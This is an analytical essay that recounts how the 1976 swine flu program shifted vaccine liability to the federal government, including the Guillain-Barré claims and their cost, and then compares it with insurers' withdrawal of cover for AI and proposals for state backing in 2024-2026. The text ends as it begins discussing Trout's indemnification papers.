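# The 1976 swine flu program's federal takeover of vaccine liability as a model for uninsurable AI risk

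## How insurers refused cover and Congress made the government the defendant, January to August 1976

In 1976, through the National Swine Flu Immunization Program, the United States government tried to vaccinate the country's whole population against a strain of influenza that its health officials feared would cause a pandemic. The vaccine's manufacturers could not buy liability insurance, which covers compensation for people injured by a product and the legal cost of contesting their claims. In response, Congress passed the Swine Flu Act in August, making the federal government the only defendant for injuries from the vaccine. The epidemic never came, some recipients developed a paralyzing nerve disorder called Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), and the government paid claims for years. Insurers have now begun to withdraw cover for artificial intelligence, which again raises the question of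 whether the state should carry a risk that insurers will not.

### From Fort Dix to a national program

In January 1976 a respiratory illness spread among recruits at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey. One of them, Private David Lewis, left his sickbed for a five-mile night march, collapsed and died on February 4. The Center for Disease Control (CDC) found a swine-type influenza virus in samples from the base, and the Army later estimated that as many as 500 recruits had been exposed to it. The virus resembled the presumed cause of the 1918–1919 pandemic, which killed more than 548,000 Americans according to *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations*, a law review note of about 1977.

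*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which draws on interviews with the officials, lawyers and insurance executives involved, gives a day-by-day chronology. On March 13, CDC director David Sencer finished a memorandum proposing to vaccinate all Americans. On March 24, President Gerald Ford met a panel of experts that included the polio vaccine developers Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, and announced the program on television the same day. Congress appropriated $135 million by mid-April. Four companies (Merck, Merrell, Parke-Davis and Wyeth) were to make about 200 million doses, which the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) would buy and the states would distribute.

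### *Reyes v. Wyeth* and the duty to warn

Vaccine makers had worried about lawsuits since the early 1960s, when courts began to rule against them over polio vaccine. American law generally did not make a company pay for the unavoidable side effects of a correctly made vaccine. The National Research Council's *Vaccine Supply and Innovation* (1985) explains that this protection applied only if the maker gave a proper warning of the known risks. For a prescription drug, warning the doctor was enough, since the doctor would weigh the risk for each patient. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1968), a federal appeals court held that this reasoning did not apply at a mass clinic, where no doctor made that individual judgment, so the maker had to ensure that the warning reached the person taking the vaccine.

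A second case against Wyeth extended the duty. In May 1970 doctors diagnosed paralytic polio in eight-month-old Anita Reyes, who had swallowed Wyeth's oral vaccine a little over two weeks before. According to LSU Law Center's case summary, *Court Rejects Nurses as Learned Intermediaries for Mass Immunizations*, the nurse who gave it to her at a Texas county clinic had read the warning in the package but did not pass it on, and no physician was present. Her father sued, and in 1974 a federal appeals court upheld a $200,000 award in *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*. Judge John Minor Wisdom wrote the opinion, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

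Several things about the ruling alarmed manufacturers. Wyeth had not helped run the clinic, whereas in *Davis* its sales representative had helped with the campaign. It had supplied a warning and had properly shipped the vaccine to the state health department. Experts had testified that the virus in the child's body was probably a natural strain. The court also presumed that parents who received a warning would have acted on it to reduce the risk, although polio was occurring in the area and a mother told of a minute risk from the vaccine would very likely have had her child vaccinated anyway. The National Research Council complained that Judge Wisdom never made clear how Wyeth was supposed to warn patients at distant clinics it had no connection with.

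Wisdom wrote that, until Americans had comprehensive social insurance, there was a strong argument for making the manufacturer bear the loss from rare vaccine injuries as a foreseeable cost of business, which it could pass on to customers in the price. That argument depends on someone being able to estimate the cost, which was plausible for polio vaccine. But nobody had an estimate for 200 million doses of a new flu vaccine, handed out partly by volunteers in schools and churches. C. Joseph Stetler, president of the manufacturers' trade association, also told Congress that warning every recipient was "an absolutely impossible requirement."

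Senator Edward Kennedy was among those who doubted the danger. He observed that Americans had taken more than 20 million flu shots a year for a decade, with less than one liability suit for every 10 million shots. At that rate, 200 million doses would have produced fewer than twenty suits, but people eventually filed thousands of claims. An ordinary flu season was a poor guide to a campaign in which the president urged every man, woman and child to take the vaccine.

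### What the insurers were afraid of

Health officials read *Reyes* as a case about the duty to warn and the damages awarded for failing to do so. In their chapter *Liability*, Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that insurance managers worried more about overhead than about the duty to warn or large awards. A liability policy obliged the insurer to defend the manufacturer in court whether or not a claim had merit. Among 200 million vaccinated people, many would fall ill in the following weeks for unrelated reasons, and some would blame the shot. Each claim would need an adjuster, and each suit a lawyer, even if a judge eventually dismissed it. The primary insurers, which dealt directly with the manufacturers, could not pass on the cost of their own adjusters and staff lawyers.

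The insurers also had no experience from which to calculate their risk. The polio campaigns had involved far fewer people, at a time when lawsuits were less common, and no president had promoted the vaccine while running for election.

This account relies heavily on what executives said afterward, but statements from the time are consistent with it. CBS reported on June 16 that insurers feared the cost of defending claims over unforeseen side effects. David Mathews, the HEW secretary, told reporters on July 13 that the great concern was who would pay for suits that proved baseless. In their own memorandum of July 22, the insurers put more weight on other arguments. They wrote that the law was too unsettled for actuaries to work with, that casualty insurers had lost more than $7 billion worldwide on product liability in 1974 and 1975, and that the federal government should defend all the claims.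 Those losses had nothing to do with flu vaccine. An industry in better financial health might have been more willing to offer cover, though it would still have lacked the actuarial data. One company president told Neustadt and Fineberg that if the public was really in danger, "the government should take the risk; it certainly could, we couldn't."

Officials in Washington took months to grasp that insurers were refusing cover. On April 8 Merck's insurer told the company that from July 1 its policy would cover neither damages nor defense costs for swine flu claims. Merck's chairman wrote to Mathews five days later, but the letter focused on the duty to warn and did not emphasize the insurer's notice. The president of the American Insurance Association, the casualty insurers' trade body, raised the matter with the White House budget director on April 12, at the end of a meeting about something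 else, and the budget staff later had no memory of it.

HEW's lawyers meanwhile spent six weeks negotiating with the manufacturers' lawyers. On May 24 Merrell, which was due to supply a quarter of the vaccine, broke off the talks. It refused to continue without indemnification, meaning a government promise to reimburse it for claims it had to pay, except those caused by its own negligence. On June 25 Leslie Cheek, who ran the insurance association's Washington office, told health officials on a conference call that all four manufacturers would lose their cover on June 30 and would not find it elsewhere.

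HEW had not approached the insurers directly before June. Mathews considered dealing with them the manufacturers' job. Theodore Cooper, the department's senior health official, later told Neustadt and Fineberg that if he could do it over again, he would talk to the insurance industry himself, early on.

### The remedies that failed

HEW originally planned to relieve the manufacturers of the duty to warn by promising in the purchase contract that the government would inform recipients itself. But an injured person could still sue Merck, and HEW could not promise to reimburse Merck for the losses. The Anti-Deficiency Act barred agencies from spending without authority from Congress, and courts had long taken this to rule out open-ended promises. In early July the lawyers broadened the clause as far as they dared. The government would defend, or help to defend, suits that arose from its own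 failure to warn, and would owe the manufacturer damages if it broke its promises. The Justice Department accepted this version as lawful on July 11, but the insurers had already turned it down. They thought it gave too little protection, and that any protection it did give violated the spirit of the Anti-Deficiency Act.

HEW could not indemnify the manufacturers by contract alone, so on June 16 the administration had asked Congress for the authority. Its bill would have covered all claims except those for negligent manufacture or breach of contract. *Legislation*, the next chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's study, reports that only the companies liked the idea at a House subcommittee hearing on June 28, and that even the administration's witnesses were lukewarm. Insurers were asking three or four times their usual rate for a vaccine that doctors considered safe, while still covering riskier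 vaccines. Representative Henry Waxman asked Cooper whether the industry was using a possible pandemic to "blackmail the American people into paying higher insurance rates." Cooper said he did not understand the pricing either.

Cheek replied that the medical risk was irrelevant because an incalculable number of spurious claims, combined with new liability doctrines, made the manufacturers uninsurable at any price. "They just didn't believe ..." he recalled. The subcommittee shelved the bill, and its chairman, Paul Rogers, sent HEW back to the contract negotiations that produced the July clause.

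After two more hearings, in which insurance executives were questioned on television, the industry agreed to try a private pool, in which many insurers each take a share of the same risk. It offered three plans in late July. Only one was complete, and the manufacturers showed some interest despite its extravagant price. Domestic insurers agreed to cover the lower layer of losses for high fees, but no one at home or abroad would cover losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer. On July 30 the insurers reported that they could not cover the vaccine on any terms.

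That result counts against Waxman's suspicion, because an industry holding out for higher premiums would have taken them once customers seemed willing to pay. The insurers may still have overestimated the danger, or they may have expected the government to step in if they waited, given that their July memorandum had asked it to defend every claim.

### How the bill passed

While the talks dragged on, the manufacturers kept their vaccine in bulk and declined to bottle it. By late July they had about 100 million doses, still weeks away from use. Merrell announced that it would stop buying the eggs it needed for production. Gregory Ahart of the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later testified that unresolved liability questions were the main reason first deliveries slipped from July to October. Ahart (1977) added in *The Swine Flu Program* that three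 of the four companies reported working at full capacity during the delay.

The medical case for hurry had meanwhile weakened, since there had been no case of swine flu anywhere in the world for six months. On July 19 Ford asked Cooper whether the assumptions made in March had changed. Cooper said a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, and Ford decided to continue the program.

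HEW's general counsel and Rogers's staff director wanted an alternative to indemnification and settled on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for injuries in federal court, before a judge without a jury. They drafted an adaptation of it over a weekend. As they worked, newspapers began to report a severe and sometimes fatal respiratory disease among people who had attended an American Legion convention in Pennsylvania. For four days swine flu seemed a possible cause of what the press named Legionnaires' disease. On August 3 Mathews raised that possibility before Rogers's subcommittee, which approved the bill.

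On August 5 the CDC announced that its laboratories had ruled out swine flu, and the full House Commerce Committee promptly stopped work on the bill. The scare alone was not enough to pass it, but it had shown members how a real outbreak would look on television with the vaccine still in vats and Congress about to leave for its recess. Ford complained on camera. Kennedy disliked legislating so hastily on something so novel, but he took the bill through his subcommittee, and the Senate passed it by voice vote on August 10. The House passed it the same day by three to one, under a rule that barred amendments and without copies for its members. Ford signed it on August 12.

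### The Swine Flu Act

The Act, *Public Law 94-380* (1976), made a claim against the United States an injured person's only remedy and barred separate suits against any "program participant." That term covered the manufacturers and distributors, as well as agencies and health workers who gave the shots free of charge and followed the official consent procedure. If someone sued a participant anyway, the Attorney General certified that the claim arose from the program and moved the case to federal court if necessary, and the United States replaced the participant as defendant. In *Sparks v. Wyeth Laboratories*, Donna Sparks sued all four manufacturers for $6,675,210, and the government moved to substitute itself as defendant.

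The Federal Tort Claims Act ordinarily covers negligence but excuses the government where an employee took due care in carrying out a statute or exercised discretion that the law allowed (the discretionary-function exception). Congress removed both defenses for claims based on what a program participant had done. It also let claimants use any theory of liability that state law would have allowed against the participant, including breach of warranty and strict liability, under which a maker pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Claimants lost the right to a jury trial and, in nearly all cases, the chance of punitive damages.

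In return, manufacturers could not profit from the swine flu vaccine, though they could earn a reasonable profit on the vaccine against another strain, A/Victoria, that some doses also contained. They also had to cooperate in the government's defense of claims, and a court could strip an uncooperative company of its protection and make it the defendant again. After paying a claimant, the government could sue any participant whose negligence or breach of contract had caused the injury, and recover that part of the damages and its legal costs.

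The duty to warn passed to HEW, which had to produce a written consent form explaining the risks and benefits and tell recipients about their legal rights. The form mentioned a possible "severe or potentially fatal reaction" but did not use the word "paralysis". Information about making a claim was on a separate sheet, in the seventh of eight paragraphs. *Apportioning Liability in Mass Inoculations* predicted that GBS patients would probably win on the ground of inadequate warning, for which the government was now responsible instead of Wyeth.

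Suppose that a woman in Ohio signs the consent form in November 1976, gets a free shot, and three weeks later cannot move her legs. She sends a claim for a stated sum to the Public Health Service. Under an agreement that the Justice Department and HEW made that autumn, described in GAO's 1981 review of the claims process, Justice Department lawyers collect her medical records, analyze the case and recommend an answer, and HEW decides. If HEW offers a settlement and she accepts, the Treasury pays her. If HEW refuses her claim or does not answer within six months, she can sue the United States in a federal district court, where she might argue under Ohio law that the form failed to warn her. If she instead starts by suing Wyeth in an Ohio court, the government takes over as defendant. If that suit is dismissed because she did not file a claim first, she still has at least 30 days to file one.

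If she wins, the Treasury pays the judgment, and Wyeth's conduct matters only after that. If Wyeth made the batch carelessly, the government can sue the company to recover the money. If the vaccine was sound and her paralysis was an unavoidable side effect, taxpayers bear the loss.

Under indemnification, Wyeth would have remained the defendant, answering the complaint and perhaps facing a local jury before billing the government. Under the Act, federal employees processed the claims and federal lawyers fought the baseless ones, so the insurers avoided the cost that worried them most. The arrangement was not insurance either, because the government charged the manufacturers no premium, set no limit on what it might pay, and did not try to price the risk.

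Congress justified taking on the liability by citing the government's "unique role" in starting, planning and running the program. Mathews had written to the House Judiciary Committee that the solution should set no precedent for smaller programs in which the government did less. The White House file on the bill, *S. 3735 Program of Swine Flu Immunization* (1976), shows that the budget office thought the Act might become a precedent anyway, because it described its claims procedure as serving until Congress found a permanent one and ordered HEW to study the alternatives.

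The right of recourse left the manufacturers exposed only to government suits over their own negligence, and they easily found insurers for this. On August 9, three days before Ford signed the bill, executives and brokers met in Washington and quickly filled the first $20 million of a new plan. By September 10 the plan was fully subscribed, with $220 million of cover above $10 million that the manufacturers insured themselves. The insurers collected premiums of $8.5 million according to Neustadt and Fineberg, or $8.7 million according to GAO (1979). The government paid for both the premiums and the self-insurance, because they counted as production costs. Ahart told Congress in 1977 that the insurers might keep nearly all of the premium as profit. In July they had refused to cover the same vaccine at any price, but the government had since taken over the baseless suits and the no-fault claims,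 which left them to insure only ordinary negligence at four drug companies, a familiar kind of risk.

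## The Guillain-Barré claims and what the program cost, from October 1976

Vaccination began on October 1, 1976, and by mid-December more than 40 million Americans had taken the shot. Nobody knows the exact number. The CDC estimated 43.3 million, an epidemiologist who later testified for the government published a figure of 41.5 million, and the National Research Council's *Liability for the Production and Sale of Vaccines* (1985) gives over 45 million. Some clinics reported inflated counts, and some estimates were based on the amount of vaccine shipped, without subtracting waste. The epidemic did not come. Laboratories never isolated the virus outside Fort Dix, according to *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*, a modeling study.

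Before the first shots, the CDC had set up a system for collecting reports of illness after vaccination. By December 2 it had learned of two clusters of Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS), four cases in Minnesota and three in Alabama. In GBS, immune cells attack the fatty insulation around the nerves, and the nerves then fail to carry signals to the muscles. Judge Suttle recounted these events in *Padgett v. United States* (1982), the case of a 30-year-old Texan who became so paralyzed that he could not blink.

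On December 14 the CDC announced 54 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS) in ten states, 30 of them in people who had been vaccinated within the previous month. Data from four states then suggested that GBS was about seven times as common among vaccinated people as among others. CDC staff and outside experts agreed unanimously on a December 16 conference call to suspend vaccination for about a month (Thomas 1983, *Varga v. United States*), but it never resumed. Sencer, the CDC director who had proposed the program, later argued in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* that if swine flu had been spreading, the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed this small risk.

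### How strong the link was

People also get GBS without vaccination, often after an infection, and in 1976 nobody had a reliable figure for how many. The CDC therefore asked neurologists and health departments to report every new case, whether or not the patient had been vaccinated, and collected reports until January 31, 1977. Lawrence Schonberger and his CDC colleagues analyzed 1,098 of the reported cases.

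According to Schwarzer (1982), in *Cook v. United States*, they divided the number of cases in each group by the number of people in it. The rate among the unvaccinated was 0.22 cases per million people per week. For the vaccinated, they calculated a separate rate for each week since the shot, and found over 1 case per million in the first week, over 2.5 in the second, nearly 3.5 in the third and just over 1 in the fourth. The relative risk, which is the ratio of the vaccinated rate to the unvaccinated rate, peaked at about 16.

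The weak point in the evidence was how cases were reported. By December doctors had read about the suspected link, and many knew that the government had taken over liability, so they had reasons to look for GBS in vaccinated patients and report it. After the halt, the reported rate among the unvaccinated fell by about half, though nobody thought the disease itself had become rarer. To check whether doctors had diagnosed GBS more loosely in vaccinated patients, the CDC compared the severity of cases in vaccinated and unvaccinated people and found no difference on average. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors might still have considered GBS sooner when they knew a patient had been vaccinated.

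In the fall of 1981 the Justice Department, which was defending the lawsuits, assembled a panel under the epidemiologist Alexander Langmuir to re-examine the CDC's records. In 1984 the panel put the risk at 1 in 200,000, half the earlier estimate of 1 in 100,000, and reported excess cases only in the first six weeks after vaccination. For 45 million people, the earlier estimate implies about 450 cases caused by the vaccine, while the panel counted between 211 and 246. Although the defendant had recruited the panel, its members included a former editor of a leading epidemiology journal, and they acknowledged that publicity might have inflated even their lower figure.

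Later reviewers have mostly accepted the link but disagreed about its size. Salmon and Halsey's *Guillain-Barré Syndrome and Vaccinations* (2013) still gave about one extra case per 100,000 people, with a risk seven to eight times normal in the first six weeks. Poland, Poland and Howe's *Influenza vaccine and Guillain-Barré syndrome* (2013) cited the same range but argued that the vaccine had probably caused fewer cases. A New England Journal of Medicine summary puts the risk at 4.0 to 7.8 times normal, and reports that studies of later flu vaccines found either no increase or about one extra case per million. Nobody has established how the 1976 vaccine caused the disease.

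### Califano's concession

Joseph Califano became President Jimmy Carter's HEW secretary in early 1977. In his introduction to Neustadt and Fineberg's study, he recalls having to decide within two weeks whether to release flu vaccine that officials had withheld because of GBS. The injury claims took longer to deal with. On June 20, 1978, he announced that people with GBS would no longer have to prove negligence and would have to show only that the vaccine had caused their illness and what harm they had suffered.

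He gave two reasons. The consent form had not told people of the 1 in 100,000 risk of GBS or the 1 in 2 million risk of dying from it. The government had also urged millions of people to take the shot and paid for the campaign, so it owed them "just compensation" without a long fight over negligence. In practice, the Justice Department admitted liability whenever GBS had set in within ten weeks of the shot.

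The National Research Council doubted that Califano had the authority to do this, because Congress had considered and rejected changes to the liability rules when it passed the Swine Flu Act. It also did not see why the government should be liable for failing to mention GBS if nobody could have foreseen it, and it noted that the form had mentioned severe or fatal reactions. When claimants' lawyers tried to question Califano under oath about his reasons, the government's counsel objected and the court upheld the objection.

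The Justice Department had a simpler justification available for conceding the typical GBS case. It could settle lawsuits, and after *Reyes* it had good reason to fear losing these. It had also given thousands of claims to a small office, occasionally helped by federal attorneys with many other duties. The concession left that office with disputes it could defend largely on paper, which the National Research Council suspected was the real motive.

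### From relative risk to proof of cause

A claimant in a civil case has to show that the vaccine more likely than not caused the illness. No medical test could distinguish GBS due to the vaccine from GBS due to anything else, so the courts turned to the CDC's rates. Suttle set out the formula in *Padgett*:

probability that the vaccine caused a case = (relative risk − 1) ÷ relative risk

Suppose that in one week there is 1 case per million among unvaccinated people and 4 per million among people who had the shot three weeks earlier. One of those four would have fallen ill anyway, so the relative risk is 4 and the probability that the shot caused any one of the four cases is three in four. With a relative risk of 2 the probability is one in two, so any figure above 2 satisfies the legal standard. The ten-week limit came from this threshold, because in Schonberger's figures the relative risk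 dropped below 2 shortly before the tenth week.

The rule compensates either every patient or none. At a relative risk of 4, the government pays all of them, including the one in four who would have fallen ill without the vaccine. At 1.9 it pays nobody, although the vaccine caused almost half of the cases.

Freedman and Stark (1999) concluded in *The Swine Flu Vaccine and Guillain-Barré Syndrome* that a relative risk falls well short of proving what caused a particular person's illness. Biased data can distort the ratio, and so can confounding, where some other factor accounts for the association. The ratio is also only an average over people who differ from one another. John Padgett, the Texan in Suttle's case, had a respiratory infection ten days before his first symptoms, and about 60 percent of GBS patients have some infection in the three weeks before theirs. A group average would therefore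 have overstated the odds that the vaccine was to blame even if he had fallen ill in the third week after his shot, and he fell ill in the sixteenth. Suttle ruled against him and awarded the government its costs, although Padgett had spent five months in hospital and had medical bills of more than $43,000.

The three claimants in *Cook* fell ill between twelve and fourteen weeks after vaccination. Their expert, the economist Donald Bear, adjusted the CDC data for cases that went unreported after the halt. He estimated 0.79 cases per million per week among people vaccinated thirteen to eighteen weeks earlier, against 0.24 among the unvaccinated, a relative risk of 3.3. The government's epidemiologist, Thomas Mack, replied that the normal rate was at least 0.31. Estimates of the normal rate from seven studies ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. Schwarzer declined to choose among them and held that the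 claimants had to show a rate more than twice the highest. They lost because Bear's 0.79 was only 1.8 times 0.44.

With Mack's normal rate of 0.31, the relative risk fell below 2 after the fifth or sixth week, so the government had probably been conceding about a month's worth of cases that it could have contested. Small changes in the assumptions could raise or lower the relative risk substantially. In *Varga*, the claimant's expert first assumed that 41.5 million people had taken the vaccine and got a relative risk of 4.29 for weeks eleven to sixteen. With the CDC's figure of 43.3 million, he got 3.24. Thomas did not accept that result or the method behind it.

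### Liability beyond the ten-week limit

Most judges kept to the government's time limit between vaccination and the onset of GBS, but a few did not. In *Hockett v. United States*, doctors diagnosed GBS six months after the claimant's shot, with no sign that it had begun earlier. Her expert, a biochemist named Eylar, testified that her batch of vaccine contained a chicken nerve protein and that her blood contained antibodies to it. At least six other courts had found his theory speculative or unpersuasive. But the government's lawyer did not object to his testimony in time, and in 1984 an appeals court upheld an award of $324,275.61. The National Research Council called it a windfall that nobody else in her situation received.

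A month after her shot, Verlin Unthank, a 38-year-old woman from Salt Lake City, developed transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord distinct from GBS. Within an hour she could not walk. Judge Finesilver awarded her damages in *Unthank v. United States*, while stating that he did not find the government negligent or rely on any theory of tort liability. He relied instead on what he took to be the purpose of the Swine Flu Act and on Califano's policy, which he saw no reason to confine to GBS. He also called for a national no-fault scheme for people injured in vaccination programs. In 1984 an appeals court upheld the result and added new grounds, among them that the consent form was inadequate, although Finesilver had said it was adequate.

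Judge Myron Bright raised the most serious worry about these rulings in *Petty v. United States*, that a strict rule on warnings like the court's would probably make any future mass vaccination impossible. Petty had gone to hospital with serum sickness, an immune reaction to a foreign protein, eight days after his shot. The trial court found the government liable under the Act itself, but in 1982 the appeals court sent the case back because the Act left liability to state law. The trial court then found for Petty again, under an Iowa informed-consent law that required doctors to list a procedure's known risks, such as death or paralysis, with the probability of each. In 1984 the appeals court agreed, and held that without the Act the manufacturer, Merrell, would have been strictly liable. Bright dissented, arguing that a warning of severe or fatal reactions told people more than a list of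 diseases would.

Both appeals courts used Califano's announcement against the government. The National Research Council argued that a concession that rests on no identifiable legal principle tends to grow, because judges feel pressure to treat similar claimants alike. This explains *Unthank* persuasively, though the money involved was small. The Justice Department had won 209 judgments by the end of 1983, and the two appeals rulings came too late to influence most of the other cases. If they had come in 1979, the government might have lost many more cases.

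### The bill

By January 1981, when GAO reviewed the handling of claims, people had filed almost 4,000 claims and about 1,000 lawsuits. GAO's *Processing of Claims Resulting From the Swine Flu Program* (1981) estimated from a sample of 722 claims that the Justice Department took an average of 403 days to recommend a decision, although the Act let people sue if they had no answer after six months. Claimants were slow to send their records, and the department had no good system for reminding them and too few people to review the medical evidence. Neither the Justice Department nor the health department kept statistics on how many claims were outstanding or what injuries claimants alleged.

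By December 15, 1983, people had filed 4,152 claims demanding $3.09 billion and 1,601 suits demanding $2.18 billion. The two sums overlap, since a claimant had to file a claim before suing. Justice Department figures published by the National Research Council show what the government had paid by then:

| How the claimant was paid | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement of a claim during the agency's review | 277 | $6.7 million |
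| Settlement after the agency had missed the six-month deadline | 386 | $33.2 million |
| Judgment, with the government conceding liability | 47 | $16.4 million |
| Judgment, with the government contesting liability | 37 | $16.7 million |
| Total | 747 | $73.0 million |

The exact total is $72,955,285, which the National Research Council's text rounds up to "more than $73 million". That is less than $2 per person vaccinated, and more than half of the $135 million Congress had appropriated for the program. About three-quarters of the total went to people whose cases the government had settled or conceded. The government's policy was to settle only cases of GBS that began within ten weeks of vaccination.

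The National Research Council found six decisions in which a claimant outside the ten-week GBS policy won, and believed there were no others. But the Justice Department counted 37 judgments for claimants in cases where it had not conceded liability. Many of the 37 may have been disputes over whether symptoms began before or after the tenth week; if they weren't, the count of six is too low.

The $73 million was not the final cost, because the government still faced 372 suits demanding $661 million. By October 1984 it had lost ten more judgments. Of the 670 awards made by then, over half were for less than $50,000 and eight were for $1 million or more. The totals also leave out what the government spent on its own lawyers, medical reviewers and expert witnesses.

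The government still had its right of recourse against a negligent manufacturer, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado noted in *In Re Swine Flu Immunization Products Liability* (1980). Califano's policy made such a suit harder to bring, because the government was now paying people without anyone having established negligence and would have had to prove the manufacturer's negligence itself.

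### What private insurers would have faced

The insurers were right to fear a flood of claims that would be expensive to fight even when they had no merit. The government denied 2,794 of the 4,152 claims. By December 1983, 1,229 suits had ended, 800 of them in a dismissal or a government win.

The damages were also larger than the insurers had been willing to cover. In July 1976 nobody would insure losses above $12.5 million per manufacturer, or $50 million for all four. By 1983 the government had paid more than $50 million in damages, excluding its legal costs, even though the program stopped after eleven weeks. If 200 million people had taken the vaccine, with injuries and payments at the same rate, the bill would have been about $325 million, more than the $230 million of insurance and self-insurance that the companies arranged once the Act had removed most of the risk.

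Private defendants might have paid more than the government did for the same injuries. They would have faced juries, which lawyers generally consider less predictable than judges and more sympathetic to the injured. Many trials would have been in state courts, sometimes in the claimant's home town, before an elected judge and with the local doctor as a witness. Juries could also have awarded punitive damages, which the Act almost entirely ruled out.

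But companies also spend far more on their defense than the Justice Department did. The department often relied on documents and on experts who had never examined the claimant, and judges knew that an award would be negligible to the Treasury. A manufacturer might not have conceded the GBS cases. In *Stanback v. Parke-Davis* (1981), a patient had developed GBS after getting a flu shot at a doctor's office in the fall of 1976. That vaccine contained only the A/Victoria strain, so the Act did not apply and the company had to defend itself. It won because the doctor testified that he would not have passed on a warning even if Parke-Davis had supplied one. Mass clinics had no such doctor, so this one case doesn't settle how the companies would have fared against claims from people vaccinated there.

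The National Research Council thought the Act's major mistake might prove to be giving the defense to officials who had no long-term stake in the legal rules. The Justice Department was defending a single program that had already ended, while vaccine makers would face the resulting precedents in later lawsuits and so had more reason to contest doubtful points.

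## Insurers' retreat from AI and the proposals for state cover, 2024 to 2026

In 1976 insurers refused to cover the swine flu vaccine, and by July their refusal was widely known in Washington. Their position on AI is less clear. Some insurers now exclude AI from ordinary business policies and a few sell cover for it, but most have policies that do not mention it. A company can insure itself against smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot's mistakes, but it cannot buy nearly enough cover for a catastrophe.

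### Exclusions and silence

Much American business insurance uses standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), owned by the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from liability policies. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that one of them excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, told the magazine that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the clauses.

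The insurer Berkley filed a much wider exclusion, which extends to a company's AI training for employees and its public statements about AI (Hinton, 2026, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses*). An executive would have no cover if sued for exaggerating the company's AI abilities to investors or for disclosing too little. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

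In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of these requests. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counted more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for AI exclusions in 2026. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) argues that insurers have become the main regulators of American AI use by withdrawing cover, because many businesses will not do what they cannot insure.

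But approval only permits an insurer to use an exclusion. Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson of the research organization RAND read the insurers' filings for *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. As Hinton recounts, they had no data on how many insurers had put the ISO clauses into policies. They concluded that the largest group of insurers had neither excluded AI nor expressly covered it, but they inferred this group by elimination, so its size is uncertain. A business whose policy doesn't mention AI can reasonably expect the insurer to pay an AI claim that otherwise fits the terms, though it may have to go to court to settle the question.

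Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that fears about insurability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They point out that silent policies already cover AI liability, and they expect express AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, from almost nothing to a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Their forecast is reasonable for ordinary losses, but insurers are now getting permission to remove silent cover, and CSIS estimates that the cyber market took about twenty years to mature.

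### Everyday losses and catastrophes

Several insurers already sell AI cover. Munich Re insures developers and users against risks including underperforming models, false outputs and bias. One of the products it covers is an AI mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re tested itself. An insurer can price this kind of cover because the errors are frequent enough to measure and one bank's bad loan does not usually cause another's. According to CSIS, such specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer.

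In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that by 2030 insurers could offer businesses billions of dollars of cover for AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. They recommend pricing policies partly on performance tests, because agents change too fast for past claims to be a good guide. The report's many contributors include employees of insurers, OpenAI and Anthropic, though not all contributors endorse every claim. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and would gain from such a market.

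Existing cases give insurers little information about accidents. RAND found that 150 of 249 lawsuits over generative AI concerned intellectual property or how developers had trained their models. Of 713 publicly recorded incidents, 599 involved misinformation or deepfakes. Both sets are almost useless for estimating how often an AI agent will shut down a factory, much as years of ordinary flu shots gave insurers little information about the swine flu campaign.

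Copyright suits have already exceeded AI developers' insurance. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of the $1.5 billion it agreed to pay to settle a copyright case. The settlement was not a catastrophe, and the company could afford it.

A catastrophe would be difficult to insure because the claims would arrive together. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the underlying models for more than 80 percent of business deployments. A defect in one model could therefore hurt thousands of policyholders at once, and an insurer that had spread its policies across hospitals, banks and retailers would still be exposed to the same risk in each. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude failures of upstream model providers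 for now, a significant concession given that they want the market to grow.

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria known as the Berliner framework. CSIS, drawing on an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, concludes that generative AI fails three of them outright because the maximum loss is too large, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers cannot see which models their customers run or how carefully they run them. Better inspection could let insurers see how customers use AI, and data on incidents would help them estimate how often losses will occur, but neither would reduce the maximum loss.

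Anthropic warned in the share prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm AI incidents could cause, as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It added that one insurer, or the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies fill prospectuses with warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence that a disaster is likely. The claim about capacity is more credible because it fits the low limits that insurers offer.

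### Trout's federal indemnification

Before joining the insurance business, Trout wrote two papers on who should pay for an AI disaster. Both start from the judgment-proof problem, in which a company has too little reason to avoid causing harm because it could never pay the damages it might owe.

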